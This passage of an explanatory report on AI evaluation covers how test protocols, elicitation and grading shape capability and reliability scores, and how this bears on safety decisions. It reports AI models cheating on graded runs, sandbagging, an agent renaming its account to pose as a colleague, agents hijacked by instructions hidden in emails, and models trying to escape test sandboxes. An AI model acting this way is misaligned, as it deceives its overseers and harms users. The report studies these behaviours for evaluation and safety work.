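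Evaluators can test for leaked answers by writing new tasks, keeping them private, and comparing the model's scores on them with its scores on public tasks of similar difficulty. They can also include a few tasks that have no honest solution. A model that passes one of these must have remembered the answer, cheated or benefited from a faulty grader. OpenAI got this kind of warning by accident when GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible problems.

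Somebody should also read the full record of the successful runs. Evaluators naturally look harder at failures, because a bug might have caused them, but cheating is most likely to distort the results in runs that passed.

A claim that a model helps people needs a comparison group that works without the model or with an older one. Users' own impressions are not enough. The developers in METR's first trial thought they had saved a fifth of their time when they had lost about that much. The report should also name the exact models and the dates of the test. Repeating a whole trial for every release is impractical, but evaluators can run the newest model on the same tasks without human participants and grade it by the same criteria. This would at least show whether the old result has probably changed.

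## How much of the disagreement is method, and how much is the models?

Corrected tests and stricter grading bring the two pictures closer together, but they don't show how much of the original gap each choice of method caused. A tester can estimate that by keeping the model fixed, changing one part of the protocol and measuring how far the score moves. Where researchers have found a clear effect, one change often moves a score by 10 to 25 percentage points. A few such changes can explain most of the difference between an impressive report and a damning one about the same model, but not all of it, because models' performance remains uneven under a fixed protocol.

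### What each choice is worth

| Choice | Comparison | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success threshold | Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80% and at 50% success | 1 hour 10 minutes against 12 hours | METR |
| Token budget | FrontierMath with 1 million and with 10 million tokens | 12 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Number of attempts | Humanity's Last Exam with one long run and with the best of ten short runs, on the same total budget | 19 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
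| Feedback | Gain from resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam, without and with feedback | 16 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Wording | GAIA accuracy on reworded and on original questions, for the agent with the highest overall reliability | 16 points | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Item errors | SWE-bench Verified, where 82 of the 500 problems have serious flaws | up to 16 points | OpenAI |
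| Grading rule | AI-written patches judged by maintainers and by automatic tests | 24 points | METR |

Most of these figures come from cases where the effect was large. A bigger budget barely improved results on SWE-Bench Pro, and ordinary typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance only slightly. Feedback significantly improved the chance of eventual success on only two of McFadyen and colleagues' five main benchmarks.

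Adding the rows together would overstate the total effect, because the effects overlap. For example, a model that has already found the answer in one long run gains nothing from a second attempt.

Testers can compare many of these choices without running the model again. They can rescore the same runs with a different threshold, number of attempts or grading rule, or leave out the faulty items. A long run also shows roughly what the model would have achieved had it stopped earlier. If testers published the result of every run, readers could make these comparisons themselves. Testers do need new runs to compare different feedback or wording, because those change what the model does.

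### Why no single percentage answers the question

Some researchers have tried to separate these effects statistically by splitting the variance in scores, a measure of their spread, into parts that come from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) does this for coding agents. Among models tested in at least two scaffolds, and scaffolds tested with at least two models, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%.

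A scaffold can help one model but not another, so scores depend on which model is paired with which scaffold. An agent built by the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but gave GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. GPT-4o scored 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

Unlike the coding analysis, *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, found a larger effect from scaffolds than from models. Changing the scaffold around a model called HY4 added 11 points, whereas changing the model inside a fixed scaffold made a difference of only five or six. The two results are compatible because the models in the coding analysis differed widely in ability, while one of the *DeltaScience* comparisons was between HY4 and its close relative HY4 Flash. The share of variance that comes from models or scaffolds depends on which ones are compared, so it rises for models when a much weaker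 model is included and for scaffolds when a badly designed one is.

Some of the evidence on scaffolds comes from very small samples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a different scaffold changed GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench by 27 percentage points. That difference is four tasks out of 15, with one attempt at each, so chance may account for part of it.

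A scaffold can greatly change individual models' scores yet explain little of the overall variance, because opposite effects largely cancel out in the average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models alone and in three scaffolds, on benchmarks of safety-related behaviour such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But one scaffold, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

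Gringras also found that question format mattered more on average than the scaffold. Asking the same questions in open form instead of multiple choice changed most benchmark scores by about 5 to 20 points. Each format had its own scoring method, so part of that difference may come from the grading. In a separate check, using a simple keyword grader would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

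### What remains when the protocol is fixed

Even under a fixed protocol, a model's results vary from run to run, and how much they vary depends on the tasks. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that repeated runs all had the same outcome in 81% to 97% of cases, much as in METR's data, whereas GPT-5.5 had mixed results on roughly half of the GAIA questions. A tester can therefore make the same model look steady by choosing tasks far from the limit of its ability, or erratic by choosing tasks close to it.

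Sensitivity to harmless rewording is harder to measure, because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Compared to What?* (2026) deals with this by running the unchanged prompt ten times and checking whether rewording changes the answers more than rerunning does. On three medical triage tasks, rewriting the prompts to sound uncertain did so for both models studied. The paper treats this test as a minimum, and a stricter one would check whether the rewrite changes the answers more than a harmless paraphrase of about the same size does.

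Many reported effects of rewording have not passed even the minimum test. The *Brittlebench* estimates, for example, include chance variation. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, found that paraphrasing raised Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate on one kind of test from 68% to 76%, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 36% to 34%. With 50 samples, these are changes of four more failures and one fewer, which could easily be due to chance. Rewording probably does cause some failures in current models, but fewer than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

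The remaining unevenness is between generations. AISI found that newer models did worse than older ones on 10% to 30% of tasks. It describes the underlying analysis as forthcoming, and some of the declines may be due to chance. Suppose an older model succeeds on a task 50% of the time and a newer one 70% of the time, and a tester runs each model five times. The newer model will still score lower about 16% of the time. If both models have a 50% success rate, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time.

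Luck probably doesn't explain the whole 10% to 30%, because on many tasks a model either always succeeds or always fails. A real decline could mean that the newer model has lost an ability, or that it refuses a hacking task its predecessor would have attempted. Repeating the affected tasks many more times would remove most of the lucky cases, and reading the transcripts would help explain the rest.

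### Do AISI and Princeton disagree about reliability?

McFadyen and colleagues found that reliability rose from one generation to the next on five of six benchmarks, while the Princeton team found that it had barely improved in two years. Much of this conflict arises because the two teams define reliability differently.

The AISI measure counts only tasks that a model solved at least twice, while Princeton's outcome consistency covers every task, including those the model always fails. Princeton scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on that task. If p rises from 10% to 50%, the score falls from 0.64 to 0, because the model is now as likely to fail as to succeed.

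The AISI measure moves the other way. A model with a 10% success rate on a task has only an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs, so the task would usually not count towards reliability. With a 50% success rate, that chance is 81%. When the task counts, the model's average success rate over the five runs is 42% in the first case and 58% in the second.

The next table applies both measures to an imaginary set of ten tasks, with five runs of each.

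| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 0 | 5 |
| Tasks solved in three of five runs | 3 | 3 |
| Tasks never solved | 7 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 18% | 68% |
| Reliability as AISI measures it | 60% | 85% |
| Princeton's outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The newer model is much better, but Princeton's score is the same for both because each has mixed results on three tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found the same effect in Princeton's data, where some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they failed them every time.

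The formula can't explain all of Princeton's result, though, because outcome consistency makes up only one ninth of the overall reliability score, so a 0.3 rise in consistency would raise the overall score by about 0.03. Another two ninths measure how similar an agent's actions and costs are from run to run. Three ninths measure how well it copes with rewording, tool faults and changed data formats, and the last three measure how well its stated confidence matches its results. Most models already scored close to the maximum on tool faults and changed formats, so they had little room to improve there. McFadyen and colleagues measured none of these other qualities, so their results can't contradict Princeton's on them.

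The studies also differed in time limits and scoring. Princeton allowed ten minutes for each GAIA question and five for each τ-bench task, and scored only the agent's final result. The AISI study allowed much longer runs and counted a run as correct if any answer in it was right, which makes a model look steadier. For example, if each answer has an independent 60% chance of being right, at least one of three answers will be right 94% of the time. Over many runs, Princeton's formula would score the model's steadiness at 0.04 for single answers and 0.76 for sets of three.

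After these adjustments, the disagreement is fairly narrow. Both studies found progress on tasks with clear rules and checkable results, such as code and mathematics in the AISI study and airline bookings in Princeton's. The AISI study also found almost no progress on HealthBench, and Princeton's found almost none on GAIA. It is still unclear whether newer agents are becoming more reliable at open-ended research on the web, which the AISI study did not test. That study did find a gain of about 22 points in reliability on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions but no web access.

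Princeton could check part of this without any new runs. Its logs contain five attempts at every GAIA question, which is enough to calculate AISI's measure for all 15 models.

### A study that varied attempts and conditions together

Few studies combine elicitation and failure-finding on the same models and tasks. The closest so far is by Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They took 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, such as changing the user's password for a payment app, and planted up to four hazards in each:

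- a message from someone the user knows, asking the agent to change something that only the user should decide
- instructions hidden in a record that the agent has to read
- a request to change something in an app outside the task
- an error that leaves it unclear whether the agent's last action went through

Sixteen models tried the tasks with and without the hazards, and 13 of them made four attempts at each version. The user's request and the correct result were the same in both versions, so if a model could do the original task but failed with the hazards, the failure was not due to a harder goal.

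GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 92.5% of its attempts without hazards and 29.5% with all the hazards present. If a task counts as solved when any of four attempts succeeds, its score with hazards rises to 44%. The average across the 13 models is 64% without hazards and 27% with them, or 44% if the best of four attempts counts. For 12 of the 13 models, the best-of-four score with hazards was lower than the single-attempt score without them.

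Hazards also widened the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's best-case and consistent performance. Without hazards, the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4) was nine points higher than the share it solved in all four (pass^4). With hazards, the difference was 27 points, so a tester who reports pass@4 and one who reports pass^4 would disagree three times as much about this model.

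Differences between the models mattered as well. Four of them scored between 90.8% and 92.5% without hazards. With hazards, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.5%, Claude Opus 5 scored 45.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 27.5%. They all faced the same hazards and grading, so most of this 45-point range must come from the models.

How much of the disagreement comes from the models depends heavily on which models one compares. In a simple split of the published averages for all 16 models, the presence of hazards accounts for 53% of the variance in pass rates, the model for 40%, and differences in how models respond to hazards for 7%. For the eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are closer in ability, hazards account for 82% and the model for 11%, with the remaining 7% again due to differences in response.

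Lia and Dipta varied only one kind of elicitation, the number of attempts, and more attempts may do little to fix these failures. An agent that wrongly believes a friend is allowed to change the user's instructions could make the same mistake every time. A better prompt, or a second model that checks each action against the user's request, might help more. The hazards are also harsher than a typo or a reordered list, and some resemble deliberate attacks, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how models cope with harmless changes.

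### An experiment that would separate the causes

A fuller experiment would test every combination of model, elicitation, perturbation (the change made to the task) and grading rule on the same tasks. Existing leaderboards are a poor substitute. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that most of the scaffolds in its data appeared on only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's.

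A reasonable version could include:

- four models, with an older and a newer one from each of two developers
- three levels of elicitation: a plain run, a run with a large token budget, and a large budget plus a scaffold tuned on separate practice tasks
- three versions of each task: the original, a reworded one, and one with faulty tools
- three grading rules: automatic tests of the first answer, automatic tests of the best answer, and blind review by experts

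With 100 checked tasks and five runs per combination, this comes to 18,000 runs. The grading rules need no extra runs because testers can apply all three to the same output, though experts would have time to grade only a sample. AISI and Irregular reported an average of $10 per run for long cyber tasks. At that rate, the runs would cost about $180,000.

The repeated runs are essential because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains, a single run per combination can't separate chance from a real effect of that combination. The experiment would also need several graders wherever scoring involves judgement. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that, with one run and one judge, differences between AI judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the average score on a benchmark of conversations. Adding tasks doesn't remove this error if the same lenient judge marks them all.

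To analyse the results, researchers could use generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that educational testing uses heavily. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes its purpose as finding out how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that a researcher would accept equally. The analysis treats each result as a sum:

result = average + model + elicitation + perturbation + grading + task + interactions + chance

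Each term has its own variance. The variances for elicitation, perturbation and grading show how much of the disagreement comes from method. The variance for the model shows how much the models differ on average across all the methods. The interaction between model and method can't be attributed to either alone, because it reflects that some models respond to a change of method more than others. The choice of method can therefore determine which model looks best. The variance for chance shows how much results differ between identical runs.

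Whether elicitation raises scores as much on altered tasks as on the original ones would bear most directly on the dispute. Suppose that a model scores 50% on the original tasks and 30% on the altered ones in a plain test, and that elicitation raises its score on the original tasks to 70%. The conclusion could then be quite different depending on how elicitation changes the score on the altered tasks.

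| Score on altered tasks after elicitation | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 50% | Elicitation helps equally in both conditions, and the brittleness is a separate problem |
| 68% | Most of the brittleness came from weak elicitation |
| 32% | The extra performance appears only in the conditions for which testers tuned the elicitation |

This comparison would work only with tasks of medium difficulty. If the original score were already 98%, elicitation could hardly raise it, and the gap could shrink just because the other score had more room to grow.

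Comparing the older and newer models would show whether brittleness declines as ability rises. If the newer models lose fewer points on altered tasks at every level of elicitation, greater ability is also bringing greater robustness. If they lose just as many, the Princeton team is right that robustness needs separate work. The grading rules provide another check. If a newer model clearly beats its predecessor on automatic tests but hardly at all in expert review, much of its apparent progress is in passing tests.

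Lia and Dipta's results look most like the first row of the table. Hazards lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 63 points in single attempts, and still lowered it by at least 48 when the best of four attempts counted in both conditions.

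## Which picture should a safety decision rely on?

With all the hazards present, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% of Lia and Dipta's tasks at least once in four attempts, but only about 17% of them all four times. Both figures are correct, and knowing what caused the difference wouldn't tell a company or a regulator which one to act on. That depends on four facts about the decision:

- Who chooses the attempts? An attacker can stick to the prompts and targets that suit the model, while an airline's agent has to deal with whichever customers turn up.
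- Can anyone check success cheaply? A person who sees at once whether an exploit worked can ignore the failures.
- Can anyone undo a failure? A crashed test program costs almost nothing, but a deleted database may be gone for good.
- How many attempts will there be? An error rate that is tolerable over ten actions may be disastrous over a million.

### Sixty attempts and a thousand actions

A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model helps someone attack a server, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working. A tester who tries it once will probably report that the model failed. But an attacker who can make 60 attempts and see which one worked will succeed about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 60 fail is 4.6% (0.95^60). At the $10 per run that AISI and Irregular reported for long cyber tasks, 60 attempts would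 cost $600.

The attacker does need failures to have few consequences. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting a defender who locks the attacker out, the chance of ever getting in drops to about 34%.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 independent actions that nobody reviews, and gets each one right 99% of the time. It will make ten errors in an average job and complete about one job in 23,000 without any. If a tester gave it two tries at each action and counted the better, it would score 99.99%. That score would overstate the agent's reliability, because in real use it gets only one try at each action.

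Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reverse this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find how long a job a model can finish. If the model's accuracy per step is p, its chance of avoiding any mistake falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy, the chance falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after almost 700. An agent needs 99.93% accuracy for an even chance of finishing a job of 1,000 actions, and about 99.999% to finish 99 such jobs in 100.

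If a reviewer catches and reverses nine errors in ten, the chance that the job ends with no errors rises from one in 23,000 to 37%. Some jobs don't need to be free of errors. Ten clumsy sentences in 1,000 emails may not matter, though a single wrong payment might.

### When attempts are not independent

The attacker's 5% success rate may be an average over very different targets. If the model always succeeds against 5% of servers and never against the rest, 60 attempts on one server are no better than one. This helps a company that an attacker has singled out, but an attacker who will settle for any victim can try 60 servers chosen at random, and at least one of them will be vulnerable about 95% of the time.

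*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measures how much repeated attempts help an attacker. The attacks targeted agents powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, 25 attempts would almost never all fail, so the chance must have been much lower on some tasks.

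Attackers also learn from experience. When red teamers from CAISI and AISI designed attacks for this model, their success rate on tasks they had not practised on was 81%, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. An attacker who starts at 5% may improve, so the 95% figure can be too low as well as too high.

The agent finishes more jobs without an error if its errors cluster. Suppose it loses track in one job out of ten and gets a tenth of that job's actions wrong, but makes no errors in the others. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but it now finishes 90% of jobs without an error, and each bad job contains about 100 errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law, and reports that real runs tend to go either fine or catastrophically wrong.

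Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, then altered the record of their earlier answers to include mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more often the models got the next answer wrong. An accuracy of 99% measured on short tasks would then overstate accuracy in the later part of a long one. Models that reasoned before answering mostly did not show this effect.

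An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better than the simple calculation suggests. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has a 3% chance of making an error at each step. While an error remains uncorrected, each step has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects its errors, it has about a 10% chance of lasting 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, that chance rises to about 60%.

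Those numbers are invented, but the team also had Claude annotate 95 real failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contained only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover.

### Three decisions

The four facts have different answers for different decisions.

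| | Release without safeguards | Rely on safeguards | Let an agent act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the attempts? | Anyone who wants to misuse the model | Attackers who adapt to each refusal | Ordinary users, and attackers if the agent reads outside material |
| Is success cheap to check? | Often in hacking, rarely in biology | Usually, if the attacker can judge the answer | Often not, and nobody is watching |
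| Can anyone undo a failure? | The attacker can usually try again | The attacker can try again unless the developer blocks the account | Often not, if it involves payments, messages or deletions |
| How many attempts? | As many as the attacker can afford | Possibly millions across all users | Every action in every job |
| Most useful figure | Best result within a realistic attacker's means | Success rate of adaptive attacks over many attempts | Share of whole jobs without a serious error |

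To decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, evaluators should mainly use elicitation, with a budget and a way of checking answers that match the attacker's. The way of checking matters because a score based on the best of many attempts can exaggerate what someone without an answer key would get. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then applied stricter tests (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*). Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the basic tests but failed the stricter ones, so for many of them even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by a stronger model. When wrong programs counted against the result, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

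The same pass@60 score is more alarming for hacking than for biology, because an attacker trying to break into a server can tell almost perfectly which attempts worked. Somebody following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen has no such check and may waste weeks on a wrong answer.

The second decision is whether a model's safeguards hold in the worst case, which is when an attacker is most successful. An average success rate can hide how bad that case is. For example, CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

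A clean test result is also easy to overrate. By the rule of three, 520 prompts without a harmful answer are still consistent with a harm rate of nearly 0.6%, or more than 5,000 harmful answers in a million such prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how large a test needs to be based on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator then needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

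These figures assume independent trials, and Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one independent trial.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. The method estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolates from the ten riskiest prompts to a much larger set. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which would no longer be true if attackers invented new techniques.

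The third decision, whether to let an agent act unsupervised, requires testing how reliably the agent completes whole jobs under the reworded instructions and faults it will meet in use. The decision also depends on what the agent can damage. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would not have restored the account name.

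Software can reverse some mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of an agent's context and working environment, so the agent can return to an earlier point knowing what went wrong. This method raised success rates on long tasks, but it can't recall a delivered email. Retrying is an attacker's great advantage, but it can make things worse for an agent. For example, an agent that retries a payment because the confirmation was lost may pay a bill twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which retrying after a lost confirmation repeated the external action in 53% of trials.

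A safety decision about an agent that reads material from strangers also needs evidence about attacks. CAISI helped analyse a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

Which error is safer also depends on the decision. An evaluator worried about misuse should prefer to overestimate a model's ability, but one deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised should prefer to underestimate it. A generous score from a misuse evaluation becomes dangerous if a customer later treats it as a guarantee of reliability.

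### What people could get and what the model might do

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of upper bound that evaluators often confuse. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that people could get from a model by prompting it, building scaffolds or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates the worst that the model itself might do if real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not.

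The first bound uses a red team to represent the attackers, so its reliability depends on how the team compares with them in number and skill. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try and be more skilled. The same team couldn't represent every machine-learning researcher in the world, who may publish a better scaffold next year.

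For the second bound, evaluators need a stand-in for the model. One option is to fine-tune a copy to do the dangerous task as well as it can, in case the original is sandbagging. This can still miss abilities. Suppose evaluators have only ten dangerous tasks, and they train on five and test on the rest. If the model holds back on just one of the test tasks, training may never remove that behaviour. Training on human demonstrations may also teach the model a worse method than its own. Redwood notes that agents in one set of research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so copying people could lower their performance.

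Evidence for one bound is weak evidence for the other. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that misuse evaluators need to consider only what people can get a model to do, but that a model pursuing its own aims might use abilities nobody had found. Decisions about release and safeguards depend mainly on the bound on what people can elicit. The decision to let an agent act alone depends on the bound on what the model could do by itself, and also on ordinary reliability, because an agent with no harmful aims can still pay the wrong person.

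### Is a model too unreliable to be dangerous?

People sometimes take a model's failures as reassurance. The argument needs four premises:

1. The model often fails at the harmful task.
2. Serious harm requires it to succeed reliably.
3. The people using it can't make up for its failures.
4. The failures themselves do no serious harm.

The first premise may reflect how the model was tested more than what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart recount how GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a standard evaluation. A new scaffold raised this to 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

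The second is false for any attack that needs only one success, as in the case with 60 attempts. It is more plausible for an operation that has to stay hidden for months. A single mistake could expose the whole operation, so an agent that errs once in 100 steps would be poorly suited to it.

An attack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 bears on the third premise. A group that the company thought was probably Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, but *Anthropic discloses “highly sophisticated” AI cyberattack that manipulated Claude Code tool* reports that the group "succeeded in a small number of cases".

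This is one case with few victims. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism about the 80–90% figure, and Anthropic regarded the invented results as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The model's unreliability may therefore have limited the harm, but it did not prevent all of it, because people were there to discard the bad output.

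The fourth premise fails wherever a model has access to something important. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind had assumed that such harm would require the stealth of a highly skilled human. The review counters this assumption with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

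Neither accident involved AI, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But both show how much damage a single bad change can do when ordinary controls fail. The reviewers conclude that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm without any hidden motive.

A narrower version of the argument can still work. An unreliable model is less useful to an attacker when each attempt is expensive, failed attempts are easy for others to notice, and the attacker can't easily tell when the model's answers are wrong. Evaluators would have to show that these conditions hold for a particular threat, and the argument doesn't cover accidents.

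### Can a test show that a model is unable to do something?

Some developers argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines an inability argument as one meant to prove that a model could not do something dangerous even if it were motivated to and nothing stopped it. Tests used to support such an argument assume that the model is doing its best.

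Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. To rule out a dangerous ability, evaluators would have to be better at finding it than every attacker. They may be better than amateurs, especially if they can fine-tune the model and outsiders can't. They are much less likely to outdo a government's hackers, and they lose most of their advantage if anyone can download the model or someone steals it.

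The DeepMind review shows how evidence weakens as a claim gets broader. Barrett and colleagues found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show expert stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use.

One reply is that a safety decision rarely needs proof that a model lacks an ability, only evidence that people with particular resources are unlikely to succeed in using it. Kaur suggests testing the red team on a model known to have the ability. If the team would find the ability in 90% of capable models and wrongly report it in 10% of incapable ones, a campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that the model is capable by nine. The evidence would be stronger if new people repeated the campaign and also found nothing. It would be weaker if the model recognised the test and held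 back, because the team's record with a cooperative model would no longer apply.

Kaur's calculation also shows why exaggerating danger is a problem. If the team reports the ability in 85% of the models that lack it, not finding it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and finding it barely shifts them. An evaluation that counts every model as dangerous can't help anyone choose between them. It can also delay useful products, lead safety staff to work on the wrong problem and make people more likely to ignore the next warning.

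Redwood accepts that elicitation may not bring out everything a model can do, and suggests a safety margin, so that the developer acts while measured ability is still some way below the dangerous level. It is hard to decide how wide the margin should be. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget alone lengthened the estimated 80% time horizon about sevenfold. If a developer had tested at the smaller budget and allowed for a threefold underestimate, the margin would have been too small to cover that change.

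To account for later improvements in scaffolds and training methods, Redwood proposes treating a deployment as a series of short periods and rerunning the evaluation as those methods improve. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict or withdraw it. Once anyone can download the model, a later test may reveal a danger that nobody can remove, so the original safety margin has to cover every improvement that outsiders might make.

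Developers can also rely less on the inability claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's argument to depend more on monitoring and other controls. Many objections that would defeat a case based on inability alone then matter much less, such as the possibility that the model recognised the test. The paper even describes the case for dropping the inability claim as strong. The decision would then depend on whether the controls work, and testers would have to attack them as persistently as they had tried to bring out the model's abilities.

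## What do safety frameworks and laws ask evaluators to measure?

The main safety frameworks ask evaluators to find the most an attacker could get out of a model, and then to attack the safeguards meant to stop the attacker. None sets a minimum for how reliably a model must do ordinary work. US state laws leave nearly all testing details to developers.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. This second framework uses a lower threshold for harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

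The first document has detailed rules on elicitation. Evaluators have to approximate everything a likely attacker could extract from the model, so they use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to let people download the model, evaluators should also fine-tune it. If a model might be sandbagging, they need either a method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of what the model would score if it tried.

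OpenAI runs automated tests first. Reaching a test's preset score suggests that the model may have crossed a danger threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower work such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI uses red teaming both to gather more evidence about a model's abilities and to test its safeguards.

Both documents treat one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. The governance framework also calls for safety margins but doesn't specify their size. In practice, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out.

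According to the same document, some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but passing them doesn't prove the model has it. This works when the test is easier than the real task. A model that can't answer written questions about growing a virus probably can't guide a novice through the work, but it may be little help in a laboratory even if it can answer them. A low score is reassuring only if the elicitation was good, so the argument depends on the rules about scaffolds and refusals.

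OpenAI assesses safeguards in a separate report. For each way severe harm could happen, the company names a safeguard, a way to measure it and a minimum level of effectiveness. The framework doesn't set that level or the number of attacks a safeguard must survive. The advisory group weighs the two reports together, without a formula, and also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

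The governance framework treats reliability mainly as a sign of danger. Its lowest tier for loss of control describes a model that reliably completes complex tasks, and the next describes one that can reliably evade detection. An erratic model would tend to land in a lower tier, even though its mistakes could also do harm. The Preparedness Framework comes closer to Princeton's concerns. It lists arguments for trusting a model, one of which is that the model consistently follows instructions, even vague ones. Supporting that argument would require tests with repeated and reworded instructions, but OpenAI lists the argument only as one option.

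### What changed in 2026

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework because an upcoming model, Astra, had neared "Critical", the framework's top level, for cybersecurity. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September, OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical in cybersecurity, after strengthening its protections against misuse.

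OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the isolated systems where the company trains and tests them. Before employees get the model, testers check whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can spot unsafe actions. Outside testers also examine the most capable models before release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

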